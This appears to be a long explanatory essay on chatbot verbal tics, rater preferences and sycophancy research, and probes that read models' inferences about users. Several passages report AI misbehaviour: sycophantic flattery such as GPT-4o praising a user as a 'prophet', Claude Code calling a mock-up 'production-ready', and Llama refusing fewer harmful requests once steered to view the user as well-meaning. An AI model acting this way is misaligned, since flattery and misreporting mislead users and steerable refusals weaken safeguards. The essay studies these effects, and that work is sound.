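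Other people pretend to be the chatbot. Mihir Maroju, a 17-year-old in Puducherry, India, made Your AI Slop Bores Me, a fake chatbot on which visitors have 75 seconds to write or draw an answer to one another's requests. Maroju told NPR, in *Millions of people are pretending to be AI chatbots*, that the site had received more than 25 million unique visitors in about a month. Much of the fun seems to come from how unlike a chatbot's the answers are. When the cartoonist Amy Kurzweil asked what someone was reading, for example, they said it was *Twisted Hate* but that they had preferred *Twisted Games*.

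The comedian Ben Palmer ran fake chatbot sites on which the joke was less obvious. When one visitor asked for an article on climate change, Palmer replied that the site was a joke, gave the address of the real ChatGPT and said he was too lazy to write it. The visitor still wanted the article, so Palmer had ChatGPT write it and passed it on. A real chatbot was unlikely to say it was too lazy, but the look of the site mattered more than the wording. Revoy's parrot has no text box or logo, so readers have to recognise it as a chatbot from its phrases.

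A phrase is useful for parody if it brings a chatbot to mind without any other clue and the parodist can put it somewhere it plainly doesn't belong. Gemini used "high blood sugar" six times as often as ChatGPT in texts about diabetes, but the phrase meets neither condition.

### Why overuse isn't enough

The rate ratio doesn't decide which phrases become famous. "This matters" has a ratio of 116 for Claude Opus 5.5, but it hasn't become a popular joke. Neither has "flickered", which nearly every model in *Antislop* overuses. Many people still take an em dash as a sign of AI, although some new models use fewer than human writers do.

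Wayne's searches show the same thing among programmers, who are quick to joke about Claude's vocabulary. Wayne noticed "spine" in several AI-written documents and counted the public pull requests with the word in their titles. There were more than 17,000 between January and the start of September 2026, about 20 times as many as in all of 2025. The total number of public pull requests grew by a factor of only about 1.5. The table shows the approximate increases Wayne found, adjusted for that growth.

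| Word in the title | Increase since 2025 | Increase relative to all pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| lane | 30 times | 20 times |
| spine | 20 times | 13 times |
| seam | 20 times | 13 times |
| truth | 15 times | 10 times |
| ladder | 10 times | 7 times |
| proof | 8 times | 5 times |

Wayne checked "lamp" as a joke, and it showed no unusual increase. It is a useful control because a fault in the method would probably have inflated it too.

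"Lane" grew fastest, but the word-swapping script includes "seam" and not "lane". Wayne also quotes a joke about a plugin called Bill Gates that makes Claude put a dollar in the swear jar each time it says "gate", a word that appeared in 1 of every 26 pull requests in 2026. These growth figures aren't the same as rate ratios, and a phrase can become famous long after it becomes common. But they show that a word can spread quickly through programmers' work without becoming much of a joke.

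Whether a word becomes common over several months or all at once may also matter. Use of "spine" rose by about half each month from January to April 2026, then doubled in each of the next two months. Wayne couldn't match this to any single release. Use of "load-bearing" jumped between one version of Claude and the next, and the complaint came within days. People who switched to Opus 4.7 could compare it with the model they had been using the week before, while people who saw "spine" a little more often each month had no similar comparison to make.

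### Phrases that fit badly

Jadhav sorts Claude Code's tics by Grice's maxims, which also help to explain why people notice a phrase that doesn't fit. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, so when the speaker seems to break a maxim, they look for an unstated reason. If a guest says only that the soup was hot, the cook may conclude that it wasn't good. A user who types "Yes please" and reads "You're absolutely right!" looks for a reason in the same way and thinks of flattery.

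Claude Code breaks several of these maxims, some more visibly than others. It says more than the user needs when it writes "You're absolutely right!" or "Perfect!" (which comes with a column of green ticks), and anyone can see this from the conversation. A screenshot of "Yes please" and its reply needs no explanation. Calling a mock-up "production-ready" could do far more harm to a user who believed it, but it makes a worse joke because a reader has to know about the mock-up to see what is wrong with the phrase.

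A phrase that fits can go unnoticed even when it recurs often. In the picture-guessing experiment, hardly anyone noticed that the chatbot always used "mug" or always used "cup", and either word suited the picture. "Nuanced", which seems to have put off the raters in Juzek and Ward's study, may have stood out more. But neither experiment was designed to compare markers. To compare them properly, researchers would need to insert one marker at a time into otherwise identical replies, vary its position and how well it fits, and ask readers what they noticed.

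The start of a reply is its most visible part, since even someone who skims will probably read it. "You're absolutely right!" and "Great question!" both appear there. "Load-bearing" became famous even though it usually appears in the middle of a sentence. Appearing at the start also doesn't guarantee that a phrase will become a joke. Users have complained that ChatGPT begins replies with "Yes." when that makes no sense, but the word is so ordinary that nobody could use it to imitate ChatGPT.

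People notice a poorly fitting phrase more easily when a chatbot reuses it in unrelated tasks. Someone who reads about a "load-bearing" function may assume the writer chose the metaphor for that function. If they then read about a load-bearing paragraph and, as in one secondhand report that Jadhav mentions, load-bearing fictional characters, the word starts to look like the writer's habit, because the cases have nothing else in common. Readers are less likely to notice "flickered" this way, because candles, screens and smiles in stories really can flicker.

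Programmers don't always agree about whether a word fits. "Seam" has had a precise meaning in their trade since Michael Feathers's *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004), which defines it as a place where you can change what a program does without editing it there. A reader who knows the book may think Claude is using the right term, while one who doesn't may see a verbal tic, a strange new word for the place where two things meet.

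### Who meets the phrase

Programmers read far more chatbot text than most people do. At 12.0 uses per 10,000 words, someone who reads 20,000 words of Claude's output in a working day would see "load-bearing" 24 times, instead of once at the old rate. At the new rate, someone who reads 500 words a week would see it about once every 12 days and have little reason to connect one use with the next.

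Programmers can also complain on GitHub, where an issue gives a complaint a date, a number and a page where others can add their own examples. This helps to explain why Claude Code's phrases are so well documented, and it probably makes them look more important than equally common phrases that annoy people elsewhere. But a phrase can become famous without programmers. Goblins became a joke among ordinary users of ChatGPT, and Chinese speakers joke about its promise to "catch you steadily".

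A joke does require other people to recognise the phrase. One programmer complained that OpenAI's Sol calls everything "unusually" good, "unusually" difficult or "unusually" nasty, and was astonished that nobody else seemed to mind. Another kept seeing "provenance" in Claude's writing, had raised it before without anyone agreeing, and began to wonder whether only one copy of Claude did it. Both may have found real tics, but an imitation of Sol that relied on "unusually" would puzzle most listeners until enough of them had heard the complaint.

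Being easy to quote helps a phrase cross this threshold. "You're absolutely right!" is a complete sentence that people can say in response to almost anything, and "load-bearing" can go in front of any noun. The pattern "is more than a _ it" has one of the highest ratios in Graphite's data, but nobody can say it aloud. "This matters" is easy to say but doesn't work as a joke, because people have always said it and a listener would have to know the statistics to connect it with chatbots.

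No single feature determines whether a phrase becomes a joke. The two famous Claude Code phrases both fit badly, are reused everywhere, are easy to quote and are familiar to a group that complains in public. They differ in position, and only "load-bearing" has a measured jump between versions. Two phrases are too few to work out how much each feature contributes, especially when they were picked because they caught on.

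### Silly words that people like

Claude Code's status words, such as "Flibbertigibbeting", have nearly all the same advantages. Programmers see them all day, whatever the task. The words appear on their own line in the terminal, are easy to quote, and don't describe what the software is doing. By one count, 26 of the roughly 185 verbs are about cooking. When Claude finishes, it shows the time taken with a verb from a second list, as in "Sautéed for 12s".

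People recognise these words and enjoy them. Jadhav describes a fan-made dictionary with phonetic transcriptions, a hall of fame where users vote for their favourites, and themed packs that replace the whole list with words about pirates or cupcakes. So the features that make a phrase recognisable don't make it annoying.

Jadhav argues that the only difference between the words people celebrate and the words they complain about is the setting that lets users replace the status words. The word-swapping script partly supports this, because it gives users control over what they see, and joladev recommends it as a way to turn frustration into laughter.

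But the verbs differ from "You're absolutely right!" in other ways too. If the software picks evenly from 185 verbs and a user sees 100 a day, any one verb appears only about once every two days. Nobody mistakes the verbs for information, either. Grice distinguished breaking a maxim quietly from flouting it so openly that the listener sees the point, and "Flibbertigibbeting" clearly does the second. "You're absolutely right!" looks like a sincere judgement of the user, who has to decide whether to believe it. Anthropic could separate these explanations by always showing the same verb while keeping the setting available. If users began to complain, repetition would matter more than Jadhav allows.

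### What fame does to a phrase

Once a phrase is famous, the model's developer has a reason to remove it and knows what to search for. OpenAI found goblins in its training data because a researcher had noticed them and asked for a check. Developers are unlikely to search for a phrase that nobody reports. This fits Graphite's finding that GPT-6 Astra uses well-known tells such as "delve" less often than people do but still has thousands of others.

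"Load-bearing" may have lasted because removing a phrase takes time. Opus 4.8 came out in late May 2026, about a month after the GitHub issue, and Anthropic may have finished most of the model's training before the issue appeared. Similarly, GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI traced the source of the goblins. Some decline would be likely even without a fix, because people tend to notice a habit when it is unusually strong, and the next version, trained on a different mix of data, will often be less extreme.

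Human writers respond faster. Some programmers say they now rewrite their own sentences to avoid sounding like Claude, including sentences they would have written the same way years ago. If writers halve their use of a phrase, its rate ratio doubles even if the model stays the same, and the phrase becomes a better sign of a chatbot than it was before it became famous. Writers who adopt the phrase lower the ratio.

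Fame also makes a phrase seem more common than it is. Once people learn to notice something, they notice a larger share of its appearances and conclude that it appears more often. Psychologists call this the frequency illusion. The following example uses invented numbers for a programmer who reads 200 replies a day.

| Invented figures | Uses per day | Share noticed | Uses noticed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
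| Before hearing the joke | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| After hearing the joke | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| After a new version halves the habit | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |

To the programmer, the phrase seems 18 times as common, even though the model hasn't changed. After the developer halves the model's use of the phrase, the programmer still notices it nine times as often as before hearing the joke, and might reasonably report that the fix had failed. So some reports of "load-bearing" in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 may come from readers who had become better at spotting it.

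The website that counted "You're absolutely right!" showed the day's total going up by one as the page opened, as if Claude had just used the phrase. Visitors who refreshed the page saw the same increase again. Some thought this was a neat way to show that the data were live, and others felt tricked.

Noticing a phrase is still a good way to find one worth counting, as it was for Wayne with "spine", but the count also needs checking. When Wayne searched the full text of pull requests for "ladder", more than 30,000 turned up in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much to do with it. Almost all of those Wayne sampled were automatic updates to a single piece of software, whose description mentioned "ABR package ladders".

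## Whose preferences do the phrases record?

The people who complain about a phrase usually aren't the people whose choices taught it to the model. A company may train a model on paid raters' comparisons of answers, users' approving clicks, or another model's judgments. These preferences can differ, so a phrase that survived training could have suited any of these judges, and it may please none of the people who now read it. "Delve" is the best-studied case, partly because a popular explanation attributes it to a specific group of raters.

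### The "delve" conjecture

In spring 2024 the investor and essayist Paul Graham suggested that "delve" was a sign of bad writing. Nigerians on Twitter took offence, since formal writing in Nigeria has a slightly different vocabulary. The Guardian journalist Alex Hern thought this difference might help explain ChatGPT's word choices. As Willison (2024) summarises the theory, companies like OpenAI often outsource rating work to countries such as Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. If raters there favour words common in their own formal English, ChatGPT would learn to use those words in training.

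This could happen in two ways. Workers who write example answers would put their own vocabulary straight into the training data. Workers who only compare answers might prefer the wording most familiar to them, which would be a typicality bias shaped by their regional English. Either way, the theory explains why the word was "delve" rather than some other formal verb, a question most accounts of chatbot vocabulary don't address.

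There is little evidence that chatbots picked up these phrases from their raters' national varieties of English. Companies publish very little about their raters. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, but that is a different job from choosing the better of two essays. Juzek and Ward looked for "delve" and similar words in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for many national varieties, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety.

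That check could easily miss a moderate difference, though. Most of the national collections contain about a million words, and "delve" appears only once or twice per million words in Wikipedia and in news. If the usual rate is one per million and the Nigerian rate is three, a million-word sample of Nigerian English would still contain no more than one "delve" about 20% of the time. The conjecture could be true even without a huge difference, because training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit.

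### Twenty-one words

Juzek and Ward chose which words to explain by starting with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. They checked the fastest-rising words by hand, removed those with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and stopped when they had 50 that were hard to explain. Then they had ChatGPT write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of real ones and kept the words that it also used significantly more than the human authors had. This left 21 "focal words". They counted each form of a word separately, so four of the 21 are forms of "delve".

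| Uses per million words | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.2 | 14.4 | 183 | 23 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 44.2 | 163 | 316 |
| underscores | 4.5 | 45.2 | 60 | 1,049 |

The last two columns fit the conjecture poorly. Both models came from OpenAI, yet the later one used "delves" an eighth as often and "underscores" 17 times as often, and a dialect doesn't change that fast. OpenAI may have acted to reduce the model's use of "delve", or its raters may have turned against the word. Some of the difference could come from the method, because GPT-4o mini worked from summaries the older model wrote. Even if Nigerian English explains "delve", the rise of "underscores" needs another explanation.

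Juzek and Ward compared Llama 2 before and after tuning, and the results pointed to tuning as the source of ChatGPT-like vocabulary. Llama 3 and 3.1 showed the same pattern, although the shift was less than half as large. These comparisons don't show who the raters were, so Juzek and Ward had to ask people to find out.

### Asking people to rate the words

The 2024 study recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each saw pairs of short abstracts describing the same research and chose the one they preferred. In the pairs that mattered, ChatGPT had written both abstracts, one with at least three focal words and the other with none. Half of these pairs had "delve" in the first sentence.

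After removing careless responses, Juzek and Ward had 607 judgements of these pairs. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without focal words, but the difference was small enough to be chance. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the version without focal words about 58% of the time, which is harder to attribute to chance. In the other pairs they chose it about 48% of the time, which shows no clear preference.

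The one experiment that tested "delve" found that people avoided it, but this doesn't refute the conjecture. The participants were Indian, not Nigerian, and by 2024 the word was notorious, whereas the raters whose choices shaped GPT-3.5 had worked before it became notorious. Juzek and Ward decided to separate the "delve" pairs only after noticing how many there were. They also suspect that their instructions made some abstracts worse, since a text forced to include "surpasses" will read badly if the word doesn't fit the content.

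The 2025 follow-up fixed that last problem. Juzek and Ward had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts without telling it which words to use. They scored each version by adding up how much more common its words had become in Llama's writing after tuning. "Reliance", which became about 33 times as common, added 3.2 points. They then chose 30 pairs of versions with similar lengths but different scores, averaging 7.2 for one version and 1.7 for the other.

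They also recruited 400 new participants from parts of the Global South where English has official status or is widely spoken. About 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, and their average age was 30. This group resembles the raters in the conjecture much more closely. Participants chose the version with more of the tuned vocabulary 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward conclude that participants systematically preferred such words, and that human feedback could be a primary source of the overuse.

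The experiment hasn't established a preference for these words, though a slight one is still the best guess. By the main test, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if people had no preference, but that test treats all 4,039 judgements as independent, even though each participant made up to 20 of them. A second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The plausible range is therefore 49% to 55%, which includes an even split. The second analysis looks overwhelmingly significant as published only because it compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%.

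The follow-up doesn't test the "delve" conjecture either, because Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained any of the 21 focal words. This was a sensible way to avoid the backlash against "delve", but it means nobody has shown that raters anywhere liked the word. The study also had no comparison group, so people in Ohio might have split 52 to 48 on the same pairs.

Juzek and Ward say they can't tell whether place, dialect, age or the task explains the preference. Age could explain it because raters tend to be young and nearly all the focal words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the raters might have picked up the change early. The task could explain it because someone skimming an unfamiliar abstract may take "intricate" as a sign of quality, wherever they grew up.

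If the task is the cause, the experiment may have excluded the people most likely to show the effect. Juzek and Ward dropped almost half of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks and some for answering too fast. Such exclusions are good practice in most research, but real raters often work under time pressure, and hurried raters are the ones who would judge a text by its vocabulary. Giving the same pairs to people in several countries, with and without a time limit, would separate these explanations.

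### Agreement

Praise and agreement are clearly aimed at the user, who benefits from them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines whether raters reward them. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then calculated how well each feature predicted which answer the crowdworkers preferred when the other features were held constant.

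Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the best. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also helped. So the raters slightly favored agreement, and that preference can grow, but they didn't choose flattery over truth in general.

Another experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The model that scored answers for Claude 2 rated a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the false answer higher 45% of the time. People also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These people didn't hold the misconceptions, so the false answers weren't flattering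 them. They probably found the false answers convincing, and rewarding convincing answers can teach a model to agree with users even if no rater enjoys agreement.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) returned to this question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They examined three collections of human judgements using a grader that also considers whether the user deserved agreement. The table leaves out ties, which were the most common result in all three.

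| Collection | Who judged | Winner agreed more | Winner agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Much of the gap comes from cases where the user was right and the better answer said so, but the collections differ most when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. "Human feedback" is therefore too broad a name for the cause. Chatbot Arena's visitors, who voted for whichever answer they liked, rewarded misplaced agreement far more than the annotators in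 Community Alignment, a project about differing values, although the questions and the competing models also differed.

Sometimes a model judges the answers instead of a person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for supportiveness rewarded answers to users that "validate their views", perhaps because models tend to assume that users want validation. The scheme for social harmony favoured answers that avoid correcting users who have their facts wrong.

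The researchers then trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge that followed these schemes. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the schemes favoured the opposite values. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. But the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a model can learn to agree more because of how another model turned a pleasant-sounding word into a scoring scheme, without any person having liked the resulting answers.

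### The update OpenAI withdrew

Users' clicks contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and people soon began posting its replies. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, describes a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". By Sunday OpenAI had changed the system prompt to restrain the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

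According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. The ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

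Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it sided with the users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users.

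### How people rate approval

A larger study suggests that those early users were not unusual. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for advice and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure is probably an average of gaps in percentage points, because a ratio can't be calculated for one set of questions. Those questions came from Reddit posts chosen because the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero. The models took the poster's side in 51% of those cases.

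The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the approving chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than the others, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

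Across the experiments, participants also rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and when the replies came from an AI, they were about 13% more inclined to come back for similar advice. Training a model on these ratings would make it more approving.

However, the researchers compared approval only with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. So the ratings may partly reflect how unpleasant it is to be told you were wrong, which is different from wanting to hear "Great question!" at the start of every answer.

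### Chattier answers don't win

Approval and a friendly manner often come together, but people seem to judge them differently. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human a text sounds by asking an older language model, GPT-2, how likely the text is to follow "he said" or "she said" compared with "it said":

$$T(s)=\log\frac{P(\text{he or she said } s)}{P(\text{it said } s)}$$

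In five collections of human preferences, the answers people preferred sounded less human on average than the ones they rejected, as measured by a score that is positive for "Hello!" and negative for a piece of computer code. The largest gap was only about 4%, in PRISM, a collection with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. For greetings, the more human-sounding answers did slightly better, but that difference could be chance. PRISM also records participants' race, gender, age and experience with chatbots, and none of these made a significant difference. At least for this aspect of style, the data don't support the idea that one group's taste explains the result.

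The preference may reflect the quality of the answers rather than their tone. Many of the pairs came from two different models, and the chattier answer was sometimes worse. Asked how to make some code asynchronous, one model replied, "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the other explained how. To control for this, the researchers trained a version of Llama to sound less human and had people compare its answers with the original's on 500 requests. People preferred the less human version 40% of the time and the original 36%, which isn't a significant difference. Some participants found the original friendly and engaging. Others called the new version "less wordy", and one disliked an AI implying that it was sorry.

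The Science experiments fit this. They included warm and neutral versions of the same advice, and the warmth had no clear effect on people's ratings. The ratings depended on whether the reply took their side.

Both lines of research use HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Raters in these datasets slightly favoured answers that agree with the user and slightly disfavoured answers that sound like a person. "You're absolutely right!" agrees with the user and also sounds like a person, so we can't tell from these averages whether raters liked it. To find out, someone would have to add the phrase to half of a set of answers and see which ones raters prefer.

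### One comparison and a hundred conversations

The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that GPT-4o's flattery was like New Coke, the sweeter recipe that did well in taste tests in the 1980s but provoked an outcry when it replaced the original. Piper thought that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that people hate them when they are everywhere.

An example with invented numbers shows how both could be true of the same person. Suppose a compliment is worth one point to a user the first time, and each repeat is worth 0.1 points less than the one before. The eleventh compliment is worth nothing, the user's total is back to zero by the twenty-first, and the hundredth is worth almost minus nine points. Every rater who has never seen the compliment before would still give it one point.

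Real irritation may not build up like this. Some users stop noticing a phrase, and paid raters, who read more chatbot answers than almost anyone, may tire of it before users do. Another possible explanation for GPT-4o's reception is that the people who complained had never liked the flattery, while the people who liked it in testing still liked it and had no reason to post.

To tell these apart, researchers would have to give people one version of a chatbot for several weeks and ask them about it at the beginning and the end. The studies of raters record only single choices. Even the 800 people who discussed their own conflicts rated the chatbot after one conversation. They said they would come back to it, but they had not yet heard the same approval repeated over many conversations.

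## What do models infer about the person they address?

If a chatbot is tuned for a certain kind of user, its developer may have said so, or the model may show signs of expecting that user. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, including their default personality and style (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes its audience very broadly, saying it wants more people to be able to use AI and mentioning health, science, education, work and everyday life. Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic says doesn't fully fit some models it has built for specialised uses.

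These aims are too broad to identify what kind of person would enjoy "You're absolutely right!" They also describe a company's intended audience, and training doesn't always produce what a company intends, as the goblin example shows. To find out what kind of reader a model is writing for, researchers have to experiment on the model.

### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in many small models). These numbers are the model's internal activity. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

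$$\hat y=\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf h+b$$

Here $\mathbf h$ is the list of numbers, $\mathbf v$ the list of weights, $b$ the constant and $\hat y$ the probe's prediction. To build a probe for age, researchers record the model's activity in conversations with users of known or stated ages, and choose the weights that predict those ages best. They then test the probe on conversations they didn't use to choose the weights.

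The weights also define a direction, which researchers can use for steering. While the model writes, they add a multiple of the weights to its activity:

$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h+\alpha\mathbf v$$

Adding α$\mathbf v$ to $\mathbf h$ changes the probe's score by α times the squared length of $\mathbf v$. In an invented example where the activity has only two numbers, suppose $\mathbf h$ is (1, 1.5), $\mathbf v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $b$ is −1, and a positive score means "adult" and a negative one "child". The score is 0.6 + 1.2 − 1 = 0.8, so the probe predicts an adult. Steering with α = −1 changes the activity to (0.4, 0.7) and the score to −0.2, so the probe now predicts a child.

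An accurate probe shows that the activity contains information about age, but the model may not use that information. The probe might also be detecting something correlated with age, such as talk of homework. Steering the model along the probe's direction is a stronger test. If the model then starts explaining mortgages as one would to a child, the direction does affect its answers.

### Directions for age, gender, education and status

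Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, applied this kind of test to several open models. They first measured how user attributes in the input affect the model's internal representation of the user, and then whether that representation affects the reply, which it did in every model they tested. They found directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status, and steering along them changed the style and content of the answers. An earlier prototype from the same group, built on Llama 2, showed users the model's readings of these four attributes and let users change them.

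Researchers often find such directions by giving the model artificial clues, which may not work like the clues in a real conversation. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on messages that opened with an explicit clue about the user. The probes for a Llama model scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only 0.43 on real conversations, where they had to predict the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user. Probes trained on real conversations scored about 0.7 on both. So a direction learned from "I am a retired teacher" may represent statements about age more than the impression of age that a model forms from someone's questions.

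These impressions can affect whether a model refuses a request, as well as its tone. Holmov and colleagues gave Llama harmful requests and steered its internal representation of the user from malicious towards well-meaning. Llama then refused 62% of the same requests, down from 98%. Steering the user's presumed gender had no more effect than steering in a random direction.

A model's inference about its user can also change during a conversation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that a small Llama model's internal representation of the user's age adjusted within one or two turns when a different user took over, and immediately if the new user announced the change. The model was poor at stating the age it had inferred or acting on it.

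Some cues about the user come from outside the conversation. By June 2024, ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users, according to *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025). Claude Code includes the user's email address in the text the model receives. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when the user appears to be a particular well-known AI researcher, for instance by being less suspicious of potentially harmful requests.

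### What a reply takes for granted

A model can be wrong about its user, and a probe trained on the facts about users may not detect the mistake. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the AI research lab Transluce therefore studied what a model's replies assume about the user, which they call the model's revealed belief. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model directs them to an office in Tokyo, the reply assumes they live in Japan, whether or not they do. The researchers asked Llama models questions of this kind and had another model judge what each reply assumed.

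They then trained a decoder, a copy of the model that takes the original's internal activity as input and answers questions about it in ordinary language, such as what nationality the original has inferred for the user. A linear probe needs separate training for each attribute, but the decoder could often answer questions about attributes absent from its training data.

On real conversations from PRISM, the decoder for the smaller Llama identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time. It matched the gender assumed in Llama's replies more often, 73% of the time, so it was detecting what the model had inferred and not just the facts about the user. Llama gave the user's actual gender 56% of the time when asked directly.

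Direct questions worked much worse with the larger Llama. The decoder identified gender correctly 47% of the time, compared with 26% for an open question and 6% for a multiple-choice question. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. Gender is also a sensitive subject, so a model may avoid answering a question about it but still act on a guess.

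The researchers also used the decoder to steer Llama's replies, adjusting the model's activity until the decoder's answer changed, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon. The replies usually changed to match when the decoder read every layer, but often didn't when it read a single middle layer, even though the two decoders had been about equally good at reading attributes. Being able to read an inference therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers have found what produces the behaviour.

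### Asking models to describe their users

What a model infers about a user's wishes matters more than the user's nationality or gender in explaining why it would praise them. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe those wishes. They call the answers "assumptions" as a shorthand, without claiming that a model has beliefs as a person does.

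In an open-ended method, a model had to give its three most likely guesses about the user, each with a name, a description and a probability, before replying to the message. When someone asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o's guesses were "Frustration with Exclusivity" (0.5), "Justification-Seeking" (0.3) and "Rebellion Against Norms" (0.2). In a structured method, the model scored the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as how much the user was seeking validation, information or emotional support.

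For the open-ended method, Cheng and colleagues took 500 prompts from each of six collections and counted the words in the models' descriptions. The table gives averages across models.

| Prompts | Most common two-word phrase | Outputs containing it | Assumptions containing "validation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts by people judged to be in the wrong | "seeking validation" | 15% | 25% |
| Requests for personal advice | "seeking validation" | 12% | 26% |
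| Messages about personal conflicts | "seeking validation" | 16% | 27% |
| Questions containing false beliefs about cancer | "family member" | 23% | 7% |
| Trivia questions | "correct answer" and "seeking confirmation" | 15% each | 8% |
| General conversations with chatbots | "creative writing" | 7% | 2% |

On the Reddit posts, "seeking validation" appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's outputs and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Models write these descriptions, so the phrase could be a verbal tic. Some other common phrases look like tics. "Rather than" appeared in 14% of Gemini's outputs and "not just" in 11%, and both belong to the corrective framing that Graphite found in newer models. But "validation" almost never appears in the descriptions of people in general conversations, so its use depends heavily on what the user wrote.

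The descriptions are also fairly plausible. For 90 prompts, Cheng and colleagues showed people a model's first, fifth and tenth most likely descriptions of the user and asked which was best. People chose the first more than 40% of the time for every model, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, but the difference was clearly more than chance only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

The structured scores show how much wording can matter. Two rows below come from 48 pairs of messages. Both messages in a pair express the same everyday worry, but one seeks reassurance and the other seeks information. In one pair, the first message says a headache is probably nothing and asks for confirmation, while the second asks which symptoms distinguish harmless headaches from worrying ones.

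| Prompts | Seeking validation | Seeking information or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts by people judged to be in the wrong | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| General conversations | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Trivia questions | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Trivia questions plus "I think it's" and the right answer | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Everyday worries, phrased to seek reassurance | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| The same worries, phrased to seek information | 0.34 | 0.87 |

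Adding a correct guess to a trivia question more than tripled the validation score. The models also gave high scores for seeking information throughout, even on the Reddit posts, where they often described people as seeking validation.

The scores can also change over a long conversation. Cheng and colleagues ran the structured method on eight real transcripts from six people whose conversations with chatbots had fed delusions and caused them serious psychological harm. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini gave higher scores on the dimensions that the researchers linked to sycophancy, such as seeking emotional support or belonging. Llama's scores on these dimensions fell, perhaps because it handles very long texts less well.

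### Steering the assumptions

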